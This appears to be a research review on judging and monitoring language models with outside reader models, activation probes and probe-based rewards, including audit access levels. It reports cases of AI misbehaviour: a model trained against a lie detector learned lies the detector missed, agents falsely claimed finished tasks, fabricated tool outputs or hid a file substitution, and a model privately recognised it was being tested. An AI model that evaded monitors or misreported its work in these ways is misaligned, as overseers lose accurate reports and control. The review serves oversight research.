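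Correcting a single bias can have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that made rewards depend less on length but also lowered overall accuracy. They more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people favoured the longer answer.

Stating what a reward should value doesn't guarantee that it will. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model fitted to a language model's preferences rewarded sycophancy, even though the written principles behind those preferences explicitly discourage it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that several rewards designed for factual accuracy gave credit for length, format or brevity instead. One reward ranked the original model's answers above those of the model that its own method had trained.

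### Judgments that a small model doesn't write down

Small models often give poor written verdicts, but their activations may contain a better judgment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, call judging from these activations "Representation-as-a-Judge". They had Llama-3-8B answer mathematics and science questions, and a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, rate the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. They then gave the same answers and rating instructions to four smaller models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and trained simple classifiers on these models' activations to predict DeepSeek's ratings.

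The classifiers had F1 scores of about 80% to 90% at separating ratings of 4 and 5 from lower ones, and 50% to 60% at predicting the exact rating. On most tasks they beat the same models' written ratings by more than 20 points, usually with fewer than 100 training examples per rating. When the researchers used the classifiers to choose training data for another model, the results were about as good as when DeepSeek chose the data.

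These scores measure agreement with DeepSeek, which can be wrong. The comparison also favours the classifiers, because they were trained on examples of DeepSeek's ratings, while the written ratings were produced without those examples. Some of the improvement may come from learning how DeepSeek separates a 3 from a 4.

Because the small models were instructed to rate the answers, the experiment doesn't show what a plain replay would have found. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such instructions. Its models read a question and a proposed answer, followed by "Is the proposed answer correct?" A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the answer, before the models had read this last question, 0.812 after the question, and 0.818 just before the verdict. Most of the signal was therefore present in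 the plain replay, but asking for a judgment made it noticeably easier for the probe to detect.

With an ordinary yes-or-no question, the probe did only slightly better than the verdict. Jang and colleagues' figures imply an AUROC of about 0.79 for the verdict, far above the near-chance results that Gorbett and Jana got from asking small readers whether an answer was correct. A more awkward question, "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", reduced the verdict's AUROC to 0.665 and the original probe's to 0.650.

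Jang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by comparing activations for the same answer under different instructions. They found the directions that changed with the instructions and removed them from the probe, much as Fein and colleagues removed hedging from a reward. The corrected probe scored 0.802 on the negative question, which they hadn't used to find those directions. So a bad verdict doesn't always mean the reader failed to judge the answer.

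Most of these tests had models judge their own answers, but Jang and colleagues also trained a probe on a model's activations for its own answers and applied it to the same model's activations for another model's answers. Its AUROC was within 0.009 of that of a probe trained on the other model's answers. This is good evidence that a model represents correctness in much the same way whoever wrote the text, at least for short answers to the same questions.

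### A probe as the reward

If a probe can judge text, developers can use it in place of a reward model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B, using the same kind of long factual answers as Obeso and colleagues.

One probe finds checkable claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether each is invented. Gemma then gets each suspicious claim back in a separate conversation and decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct it. A third probe scores withdrawals and a fourth scores corrections, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The probes learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. They are more complex than linear probes because they learn how much weight to give each token.

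During training, the researchers replayed the responses of the model being trained through the original, unchanged Gemma and applied the reward probes to the original's activations, not the trained model's. The probes therefore judged one model's text using another model's activations, though the two models were very closely related.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that didn't come from changes to the model's weights. Three effects add up to the total:

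- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which seems to have made its later claims more careful.
- 13 points came from the corrections and withdrawals themselves.

The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 responses to each suspicious claim and using the probes to help choose one. The original Gemma, without training, achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections.

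The system still flagged only 56% of the invented claims, and 42% of those remained unresolved. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve simply by saying less. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the system could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

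Choosing among 256 responses with the probes led to a successful correction or withdrawal nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing with Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini as the judge would have cost about $344,000, roughly 90 times the $3,800 for the probes.

The most relevant test of cross-model reading came after training, when Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on both the trained model's activations and the original model's. They used each set of scores to choose the best of 32 responses, and the success rates were essentially the same. If the trained model's activations had contained important extra information that the probes could use, the scores from those activations should have led to a higher success rate.

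This result is less conclusive than it sounds because the probes learned from the original model's activations and might have missed new information in the trained model's. A fairer test would train a second set of probes on the trained model. The two models also differed by only 360 training steps, and the comparison used a single training run. Prasad and colleagues note that the reader could be a different model altogether, but they don't test one.

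The result also differs from that of the fine-tuned Llama that hid the user's gender, where most of the signal disappeared when the original Llama was the reader. This is probably because Gemma's corrections concern public facts, which the original model could have learned too, while only the fine-tuned weights contained the gender secret.

### When the generator learns from its reader

Choosing the best of 32 finished responses puts much less pressure on a detector than training does, because in training the generator can learn to write whatever gets a high score. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can be good at choosing answers but bad for training. Some of their highest-scoring reward models gave poor training results when they were built from a different starting model than the generator or were trained on different questions.

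A generator could fool a probe on its own activations by changing either its text or how it represents that text internally. It could fool a probe on a frozen outside reader's activations only by changing the text. Prasad and colleagues froze the reader partly for this reason, and saw no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes.

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, instead based part of the reward on the generator's attention heads. They trained a small classifier on true and false answers to general questions, then froze it and most of the generator's weights. When the system answered from source documents, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 3 to 11 percentage points lower than for the best competing system. Training against a detector can therefore help even when the detector reads the generator's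 own internals, though both ways of fooling the detector remain possible.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that a frozen reader isn't always enough. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive answer is no.

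Their detector was a linear probe on the original Llama-3.1-8B. They used it to simulate human labellers who prefer a convincing lie unless a detector warns them. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer earned 1, and a detected lie earned −1. They then trained models on preferences based on these rewards.

Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies. The average reward for lying is

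2 · (1 − t) − 1 · t = 2 − 3t

Lying earns more than honesty on average only if t, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. Yet one model trained against a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset lied in 93% of its answers. At that detection rate, the average lie would have earned only 0.29, but the model had learned to tell the kind of lie the detector missed. A detector's accuracy on existing lies can therefore greatly overstate how well it will work on a model trained against it.

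With other settings, the same procedure produced mostly honest models. Three conditions made the difference:

- **The detector's accuracy.** With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a model trained in the same way lied in only 8% of its answers. There were too few successful lies to learn from.
- **The amount of exploration.** The model that lied 93% of the time learned by trying out its own answers and receiving rewards for them. Models trained with DPO learned from a fixed set of answers and lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy.
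- **Closeness to an honest reference model.** A larger penalty for moving away from the reference reduced lying, especially when the detector was weaker. With a very small penalty, the model used a strange but effective template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

These conditions may explain why Prasad and colleagues saw no evasion, but the incentives also differed. Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. In the Gemma experiment, the rest of the reward was for clear and relevant writing, which a model can produce without inventing facts.

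Cundy and Gleave's experiment covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters and one dataset, in which every lie contradicts the prompt. A more capable generator might learn from fewer successful lies. Even here, many of the lies that escaped the detector still scored higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first one.

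## How much does the choice of reader matter?

A reader from the same family as the generator may represent the text in a similar way, and may be able to use information that an unrelated reader would miss. But it is also likely to make the same mistakes as the generator, while an unrelated reader should make different ones.

### Counting the errors a reader can catch

Suppose two models, a generator and a reader, answer the same 1,000 true-or-false questions, and each gets 20% wrong. The reader flags the generator's answer whenever their answers differ.

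| | Errors are independent | Half the errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's errors caught | 160 | 100 |
| Generator's errors missed | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers flagged | 160 | 100 |

If the two models' errors are independent, the reader is wrong on 20% of the generator's 200 errors, so it misses 40. If half the errors coincide, it misses 100. The models also disagree less often in that case, which reduces false alarms, so half the flags are correct either way. Someone who looked only at the flagged answers wouldn't notice that the reader was missing more errors.

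When both models have an error rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share of the generator's errors that the reader repeats is

p + ρ · (1 − p)

In the second column, ρ is 0.375, because 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.5. This isn't a strict limit on every method, because a probe trained on labelled answers might learn that a certain kind of claim is often wrong, even if the reader would have made the same claim.

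### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. The models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Some of this agreement must occur because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

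Models from the same company agreed slightly more on their errors, but accuracy mattered more. In the regression for the 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 14 points. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

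Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes the models' probabilities into account:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answers from its own probabilities, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. In the example with coinciding errors, if both models are fully confident, they agree on 80% of questions. Independent models would agree on 68%, so κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375.

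One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

This similarity also affected judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without a reference answer. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

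The problem is worse when the reader is also the generator. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, without telling them who had written each answer. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepted 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 50% to 79% of its own.

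### Have the newest models become more alike?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an 8% error rate, this means one judge repeats about 60% of another's errors. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

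Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and two judges each make independent errors on 4% of the pairs. Both judges will usually appear wrong on the mislabelled pairs, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.46. The correlation between one of these judges and a judge with 66% accuracy would be only about 0.09. The actual correlation between frontier judges and open-weight judges, which averaged 66% accuracy, is 0.07. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but wrong labels affect the correlation much more when judges make few errors.

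Shared errors also limit the benefit of using several readers. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

The three frontier judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges (n_eff = 1.4). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine, which was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

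### Different mistakes aren't enough

The low correlation between frontier and open-weight models seems to favour checking a closed model with a weaker, open one, but the same figures also show the drawback. Suppose a frontier model makes 80 errors on 1,000 two-way choices.

| Reader | Reader's accuracy | Error correlation | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 92% | 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
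| An open-weight model | 66% | 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The weaker reader catches more errors, but about seven in eight of its flags are false alarms. That might be acceptable if a person or a more expensive system could check every flag. Adding weaker judges to a majority vote lowered accuracy on one set of pairs and raised it on another. On the 400 pairs above, the three frontier judges together were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the three frontier judges averaged only 71% individually, they were right 68.0% of the time together, compared with 71.3% for the mixed panel.

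Two readers of similar ability can also give very different results. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are almost equally accurate on trivia questions (67% and 66%), but when Gorbett and Jana used them to read OLMo-7B's answers, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.706 with Llama and 0.812 with Mistral. A reader's size is also a poor guide to how well it will work. Size made little difference in Singh and colleagues' tests on unsupported claims, and small models can be better than large ones at detecting machine-written text.

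Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to compare models using only their outputs. They give two models the same prompt and compress the responses separately and together. If C is the compressed length, the distance between responses x and y is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If the responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 800 together, the distance is 0.8. The more patterns the responses share, the shorter the combined file and the smaller the distance. The researchers then scramble the bytes of each response and remove the part of the distance that the scrambled versions predict, so that length and common characters don't determine the result.

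This measure was calculated for 38 models from responses to 100 open-ended prompts. Models that were further apart on it gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, so the measure could help narrow a list of possible readers but couldn't replace a test on labelled answers.

### Carrying a probe to another model

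If different models represent truth or safety in compatible ways, the choice of reader should matter less. But applying a probe trained on one model directly to another usually fails, even if their vectors have the same length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary probes transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, although the two models have the same width and depth.

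This happens because each model has its own coordinates. In a model with only two activation numbers, for example, a text's vector might point at 30 degrees and those of two reference texts at 0 and 90 degrees. Suppose a second model has the same arrangement rotated by 40 degrees. The text's coordinates change from (0.87, 0.50) to (0.34, 0.94), so the first model's probe no longer works, but the angles between the text and the two references are still 30 and 60 degrees.

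Bakker and Louizos therefore describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. They join a model's activations from every layer into one long vector and calculate

angle(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (|u| |v|) )

for the text and each of 300 or 600 anchors. A probe trained on these angles can run on any model that has processed the same anchors, without new labels. The table gives average AUROCs for probes on these angles. For the last column, the researchers used other labelled models to choose which probe to transfer.

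| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Transferred from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU with two options | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA with two options | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

These results are good evidence that models organise some information in similar ways. But transfer can fail without obvious warning. Transferred probes did very well on trivia questions with GPT-OSS-20B, but on mathematics the transferred probe scored 0.524, while a probe trained on that model's own labelled activations scored about 0.785.

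Transferring a probe to a new model still requires the new model's activations. Bakker and Louizos had to run the anchors and every monitored text through the target model, which outsiders can't do with a closed generator. The method could help outsiders replace one open-weight reader with another. But in the safety and mathematics tests, each model processed its own answers, so the results don't show how well a transferred probe would judge another model's text.

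*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) describes ACT-ViT, an error detector that learns from several models at once. It treats a model's activations as an image, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. Each model has its own adapter, which converts that model's activations into a common format, and a shared network is trained to detect errors from the result. Training on three models and five datasets together gave better results than training on a single model and dataset in 12 of 15 cases.

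To test the shared network on a new model, the researchers trained it on two other models, froze it, and trained only an adapter for the third. This beat the best earlier method in 13 of 15 cases. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to TriviaQA, for example, it scored 0.911, compared with 0.871 for an ordinary probe. Training on other models therefore helps, but training the adapter still required the new model's activations and labelled answers.

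Using token probabilities avoids the problem of different activation coordinates. In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) sort the probabilities at each position from highest to lowest, keep the top 1,000, and add the probability and rank of the token that appeared. The resulting detector doesn't depend on a model's vocabulary, and they report strong transfer between models. It needs probabilities from the model under test, but it works well with only the highest few, which some closed systems provide.

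### Does family resemblance help?

Probes seem to keep working fairly well after ordinary changes to a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on successors of four base models. The relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the AUROCs stayed similar. This is plausible because two directions 35 degrees apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.82. However, the probes' thresholds did not carry over from one dataset to another.

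Models from unrelated families have less in common. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scored attention heads by how well they reflect whether an answer is faithful to its context. Applying Vicuna-7B's probe weights to Mistral-7B produced scores that had a correlation of only 0.10 with Mistral's own. Rotating the weights to match Mistral's coordinates raised the correlation to 0.31, still lower than between related models.

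The overall similarity between two models' activations may not be a useful way to choose a reader. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that better alignment between models did not lead to better probe transfer. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for deception transferred between model families, but less reliably once the researchers matched the lengths of the texts. Some of what appears to be a shared representation of lying may therefore be a shared response to text length.

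### Training a reader to imitate a closed model

Developers can train a reader to produce answers similar to a closed generator's, even though they can't give it the generator's internals. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called DisAAD in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*. For each of 100 prompts, they collected ten answers from a target such as GPT-4, choosing answers that agreed in meaning. They then trained the reader, LLaMA3-3B, to predict the target's next tokens and to fool a second network, which was learning to tell the reader's imitations from the original answers.

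The trained reader then replays a new answer from the target. Cui and colleagues use the reader's scores from before softmax converts them to probabilities. Scores of 2 and 1 produce the same probabilities as scores of 12 and 11, but they treat the larger scores as stronger evidence that the reader has learned the subject. They multiply a measure of how evenly the scores are spread by a measure of how weak they are, then average the result over the answer's most uncertain tokens.

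On GPT-4's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the method had an AUROC of 0.808. The same reader without the imitation training scored 0.778, so about 90% of the method's performance above chance did not depend on that training. The gain of 0.03 is about the size of the reported uncertainty, though the gains for two other targets were similar.

One reason to expect only a small benefit from imitation is that GPT-4 can give the same wrong answer consistently, and a reader that imitated it perfectly would be just as confident in that mistake. The results for LLaMA2-70B suggest that a reader can help more by being different from the model it judges. LLaMA2-70B's own token scores reached 0.722 at best, while the 3-billion-parameter reader reached 0.780 before it had learned to imitate anything.

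Cui and colleagues also tried readers with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. After imitation training, these scored 0.777, 0.802 and 0.780 on LLaMA2-70B's answers. They think the largest reader was too confident, but three scores on one dataset are weak evidence for an ideal size. Half of the training prompts came from the evaluation tasks, so the gain from imitation might be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

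### Information that mainly reaches close relatives

Subliminal learning is the clearest sign that a text can contain information that a similar model uses more easily. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. The preference transferred mainly when both models had started from the same base model.

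The difference between model families can be large. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same one million number sequences, written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. Afterwards, the Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training, so it could use the signal to some extent, but the effect was far weaker.

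This is consistent with the limit on what an outside reader can learn, because the information about cats is in the numbers and any reader could in principle recover it. In practice, the teacher's preference seems to alter its number choices in a way that depends on its weights, and another Qwen model can pick up that pattern much more easily than Llama can. Ordinary language may be different, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which natural-language text carried a trait between different architectures.

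The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small adapter, and that it usually weakened or disappeared when the student's test instructions differed from its training instructions.

Training on a million sequences is very different from reading one answer, but Blank and colleagues ran a test closer to a replay. For each of ten traits, they found the direction that the trait instructions produced in a model's activations. They then had the model read text from a generator with that trait, with and without the direction added, to see whether the direction made the text less surprising. The direction helped most reliably when the reader and generator were the same model. Adding OLMo's directions made Qwen's numbers more surprising to OLMo and had no effect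 on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text. However, two versions of OLMo-3-7B each predicted the other's text better when their own directions were added.

A close relative could therefore be better at detecting a hidden preference, even though it is worse at catching shared factual errors. But the researchers had to know which trait to look for to run this test. An overseer with an unexplained set of numbers wouldn't know which direction to add.

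## What does this allow overseers of closed or untrusted systems to do?

A customer of a closed model receives the text of its answers, and some companies also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The customer may see only part of the model's written reasoning, or none of it, and normally can't access its activations. Zhang, Yan and colleagues point out that when a model works as an agent, users often see only its report, without the tool calls and error messages behind it.

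In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or a few activations. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights, and lets them train it further. Separately, outside-the-box access covers information about how a company built and uses the system, such as documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

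An outside reader is a black-box method in this scheme, no matter how many of the reader's activations the auditor records. It may extract more information from the generator's text, but it gives the auditor no further access to the generator. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on what the auditor can include in the replay besides that text.

### What the reader has to be given

Outside readers have done best when the evidence was in their input, such as the article behind a summary or the customer's request behind a refund. The same applies to agents' reports. In one *AgentDecept* task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clear out a Gmail account. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Nothing in that report looks wrong on its own, so a reader can detect the contradiction only if the replay includes the tool record.

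The overseer also needs logs from the system that ran the tools, clearly separated from anything the agent wrote. In an Amazon task, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote what looked like tool outputs inside its own response, complete with return identifiers. The real tools had recorded authentication errors and no successful returns. A reader that received only the agent's text would have found that the report fully agreed with its apparent evidence.

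Detecting omissions requires a fuller record than the agent's own report. In a third task, the agent had to send a resignation letter, but the PDF was empty. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote new content, attached the modified file, and didn't mention the substitution. Every sentence in such a report can be true, so the reader also needs to know that the original file was empty. The order of events matters too, because an agent can't conceal a failure it hasn't yet encountered. Zhang, Yan and colleagues therefore treat a tool result as something the agent knew only from the following turn.

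A business that runs an agent on its own systems usually writes the system prompt and keeps the logs, so it can put together a complete replay without help from the model's maker. A member of the public who uses someone else's agent generally can't do this. A regulator would have to request the logs, which may contain other people's emails and orders.

### What the first look inside is worth

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much it would help an auditor catch lies if a company offered more than text. It tests four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the transcripts, which come from Liars' Bench, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement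 it otherwise gets right.

The researchers trained small neural networks as lie detectors and increased the detectors' access in steps. At the lowest level, a detector received a compressed count of the tokens in the question and reply. The next level added eight numbers summarising the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Later levels added the model's activations one layer at a time, working backwards from near the output. At each level, the researchers also varied the detector's size and the number of labelled transcripts.

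These are the average AUROCs on the kind of lies the detectors were trained on. The top-left figure was calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17 from extra data.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Averaged over all amounts of data, access to the first hidden layer adds 0.13 to the detector's score, and each further layer adds 0.01 or less. So a company that released activations from a single late layer would give an auditor nearly all the benefit of hidden-layer access, at least on this test. Extra data makes up for most of the missing access but not all, since a detector with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer still scores slightly below one with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer. Making the detector 25 times larger adds at most 0.035 when there are 3,000 transcripts.

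The 0.13 doesn't measure how much worse detection gets with an outside reader, because all the activations in the experiment came from the model that gave the reply. The text-only detector was also very weak, because token counts can't show whether a statement is true. The lies here are wrong answers to true-or-false questions, so an outside language model that can answer the questions correctly could catch many of them by checking the answers.

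As in the sabotage tests, the activations could also reflect instructions that the text-only detector never received, in this case the instruction to deceive. Goyal and colleagues suspect that their detectors partly learned to recognise this instruction. An auditor who could read the system prompt could find it there without a probe.

The benefit of access also varies a lot between models. With only the text of the reply, the detector scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data. Mistral was also the exception to the general pattern, because deeper layers kept helping and extra data could replace missing layers. An access rule based on one model could easily require too little access to another.

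The results on unfamiliar lies are more worrying. When Goyal and colleagues applied the trained detectors to three other kinds of lie in the benchmark, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On deliberately wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. The detectors did best on these questions with token probabilities, and adding activations made them worse. Training on more transcripts also lowered the scores on unfamiliar lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average at the access levels that include hidden layers.

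An overseer rarely knows in advance which kind of lie to expect, so this drop probably matters more than the gain from the first layer. However, these detectors were trained on only one kind of lie. The broader training data in *Telling FIBS* gave much better results in new settings, so the choice of training data may matter as much as what the auditor can inspect.

### When the outputs themselves are in doubt

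Goyal and colleagues ran two further tests on small classifiers with five inputs each. In one, the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the detector was reasonably large. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the outputs, which the auditor already has.

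In the other test, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. When the auditor saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, the auditor's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of data or compute. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05.

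Results from such tiny classifiers may not carry over to language models, but anyone who replays transcripts faces the same problem. If a company selects or edits the transcripts before handing them over, an outside reader will judge the selected or edited version. Auditors can partly avoid this by collecting outputs themselves through the interface customers use.

### Why auditors want more access, and why companies refuse it

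Casper and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on outputs alone. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only unusual inputs would trigger. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors with only black-box access also can't study a model separately from the filters a company has placed around it.

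White-box access lets auditors run tests that an outside reader can't replace. They can use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, to search for failures efficiently. They can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally display. An outside reader can't find bad behaviour that none of the auditor's questions triggers, however many outputs it reads.

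A model's text can also omit the model's belief that it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model thought it was being tested but never wrote this down. An outside reader without access to the activations would have had only whatever hints remained in the transcript.

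That finding also weakens one argument for black-box audits. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every audit needs at least black-box access. They say this access works with any kind of model, gives concrete evidence about the particular system, lets auditors easily choose new inputs and repeat queries, and produces results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. But a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it, so the results may not reflect its usual behaviour. Cen and Alur do present black-box access only as a minimum, and leave open when auditors need more.

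Companies have real reasons to refuse overseers direct access to their systems. Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and people's private information, and note that outsiders have used even ordinary programming interfaces to extract training data, build imitations of a model, and get around its safeguards. Some objections are weaker. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

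They also describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. With this access, the auditor could run a probe on the generator's activations and investigate cases that no outside reader can resolve, such as two identical denials of which only one is a lie. Where companies don't allow this, an outside reader is a partial substitute that takes little compute.

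### A hundred thousand agent reports

The probe for false claims in *AgentDecept* is one example of how useful such a substitute could be in daily work. At a threshold with a 2% false-positive rate, it caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent made a false claim.

Suppose a company's agents write 100,000 reports and 1% are deceptive. The probe would catch 568 of the 1,000 deceptive reports. If it flagged 2% of the 99,000 honest ones, it would raise 1,980 false alarms, so about 22% of the flagged reports would be deceptive.

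But the 2% rate is for single turns, and the runs average 16. If false alarms on different turns were independent, the share of honest reports with at least one would be

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.276

or about 27,300 false alarms. Only 2% of the flagged reports would then be deceptive.

The probe's AUROC suggests that the truth is less bleak. An AUROC of 0.979 means that an honest run scores above a deceptive one in only 2.1% of random pairs. At this threshold, 43.2% of the deceptive runs go unflagged, and every flagged honest run scores above all of them. If f is the share of honest runs that the probe flags, then

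0.432 · f ≤ 0.021

so f is at most about 4.9%. This assumes that the AUROC compares whole runs, which fits the researchers' method of giving each run its highest token score. The false alarms may be concentrated in a small number of runs, or the researchers may have set the threshold on turns from other material.

| Assumption | Honest reports flagged | False alarms | Flagged reports that are deceptive |
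|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of reports | 2% | 1,980 | 22% |
| The most that the AUROC allows | 4.9% | about 4,800 | 11% |
| 2% of each of 16 independent turns | 27.6% | about 27,300 | 2% |

Even the results in the middle row would help a person decide which reports to check first. A reviewer who read 5,400 randomly chosen reports would find about 54 deceptive ones, but would find 568 in the same number of flagged reports. In the bottom row, flagged reports would be only about twice as likely to be deceptive as randomly chosen ones, so flagging would hardly be worth the effort.

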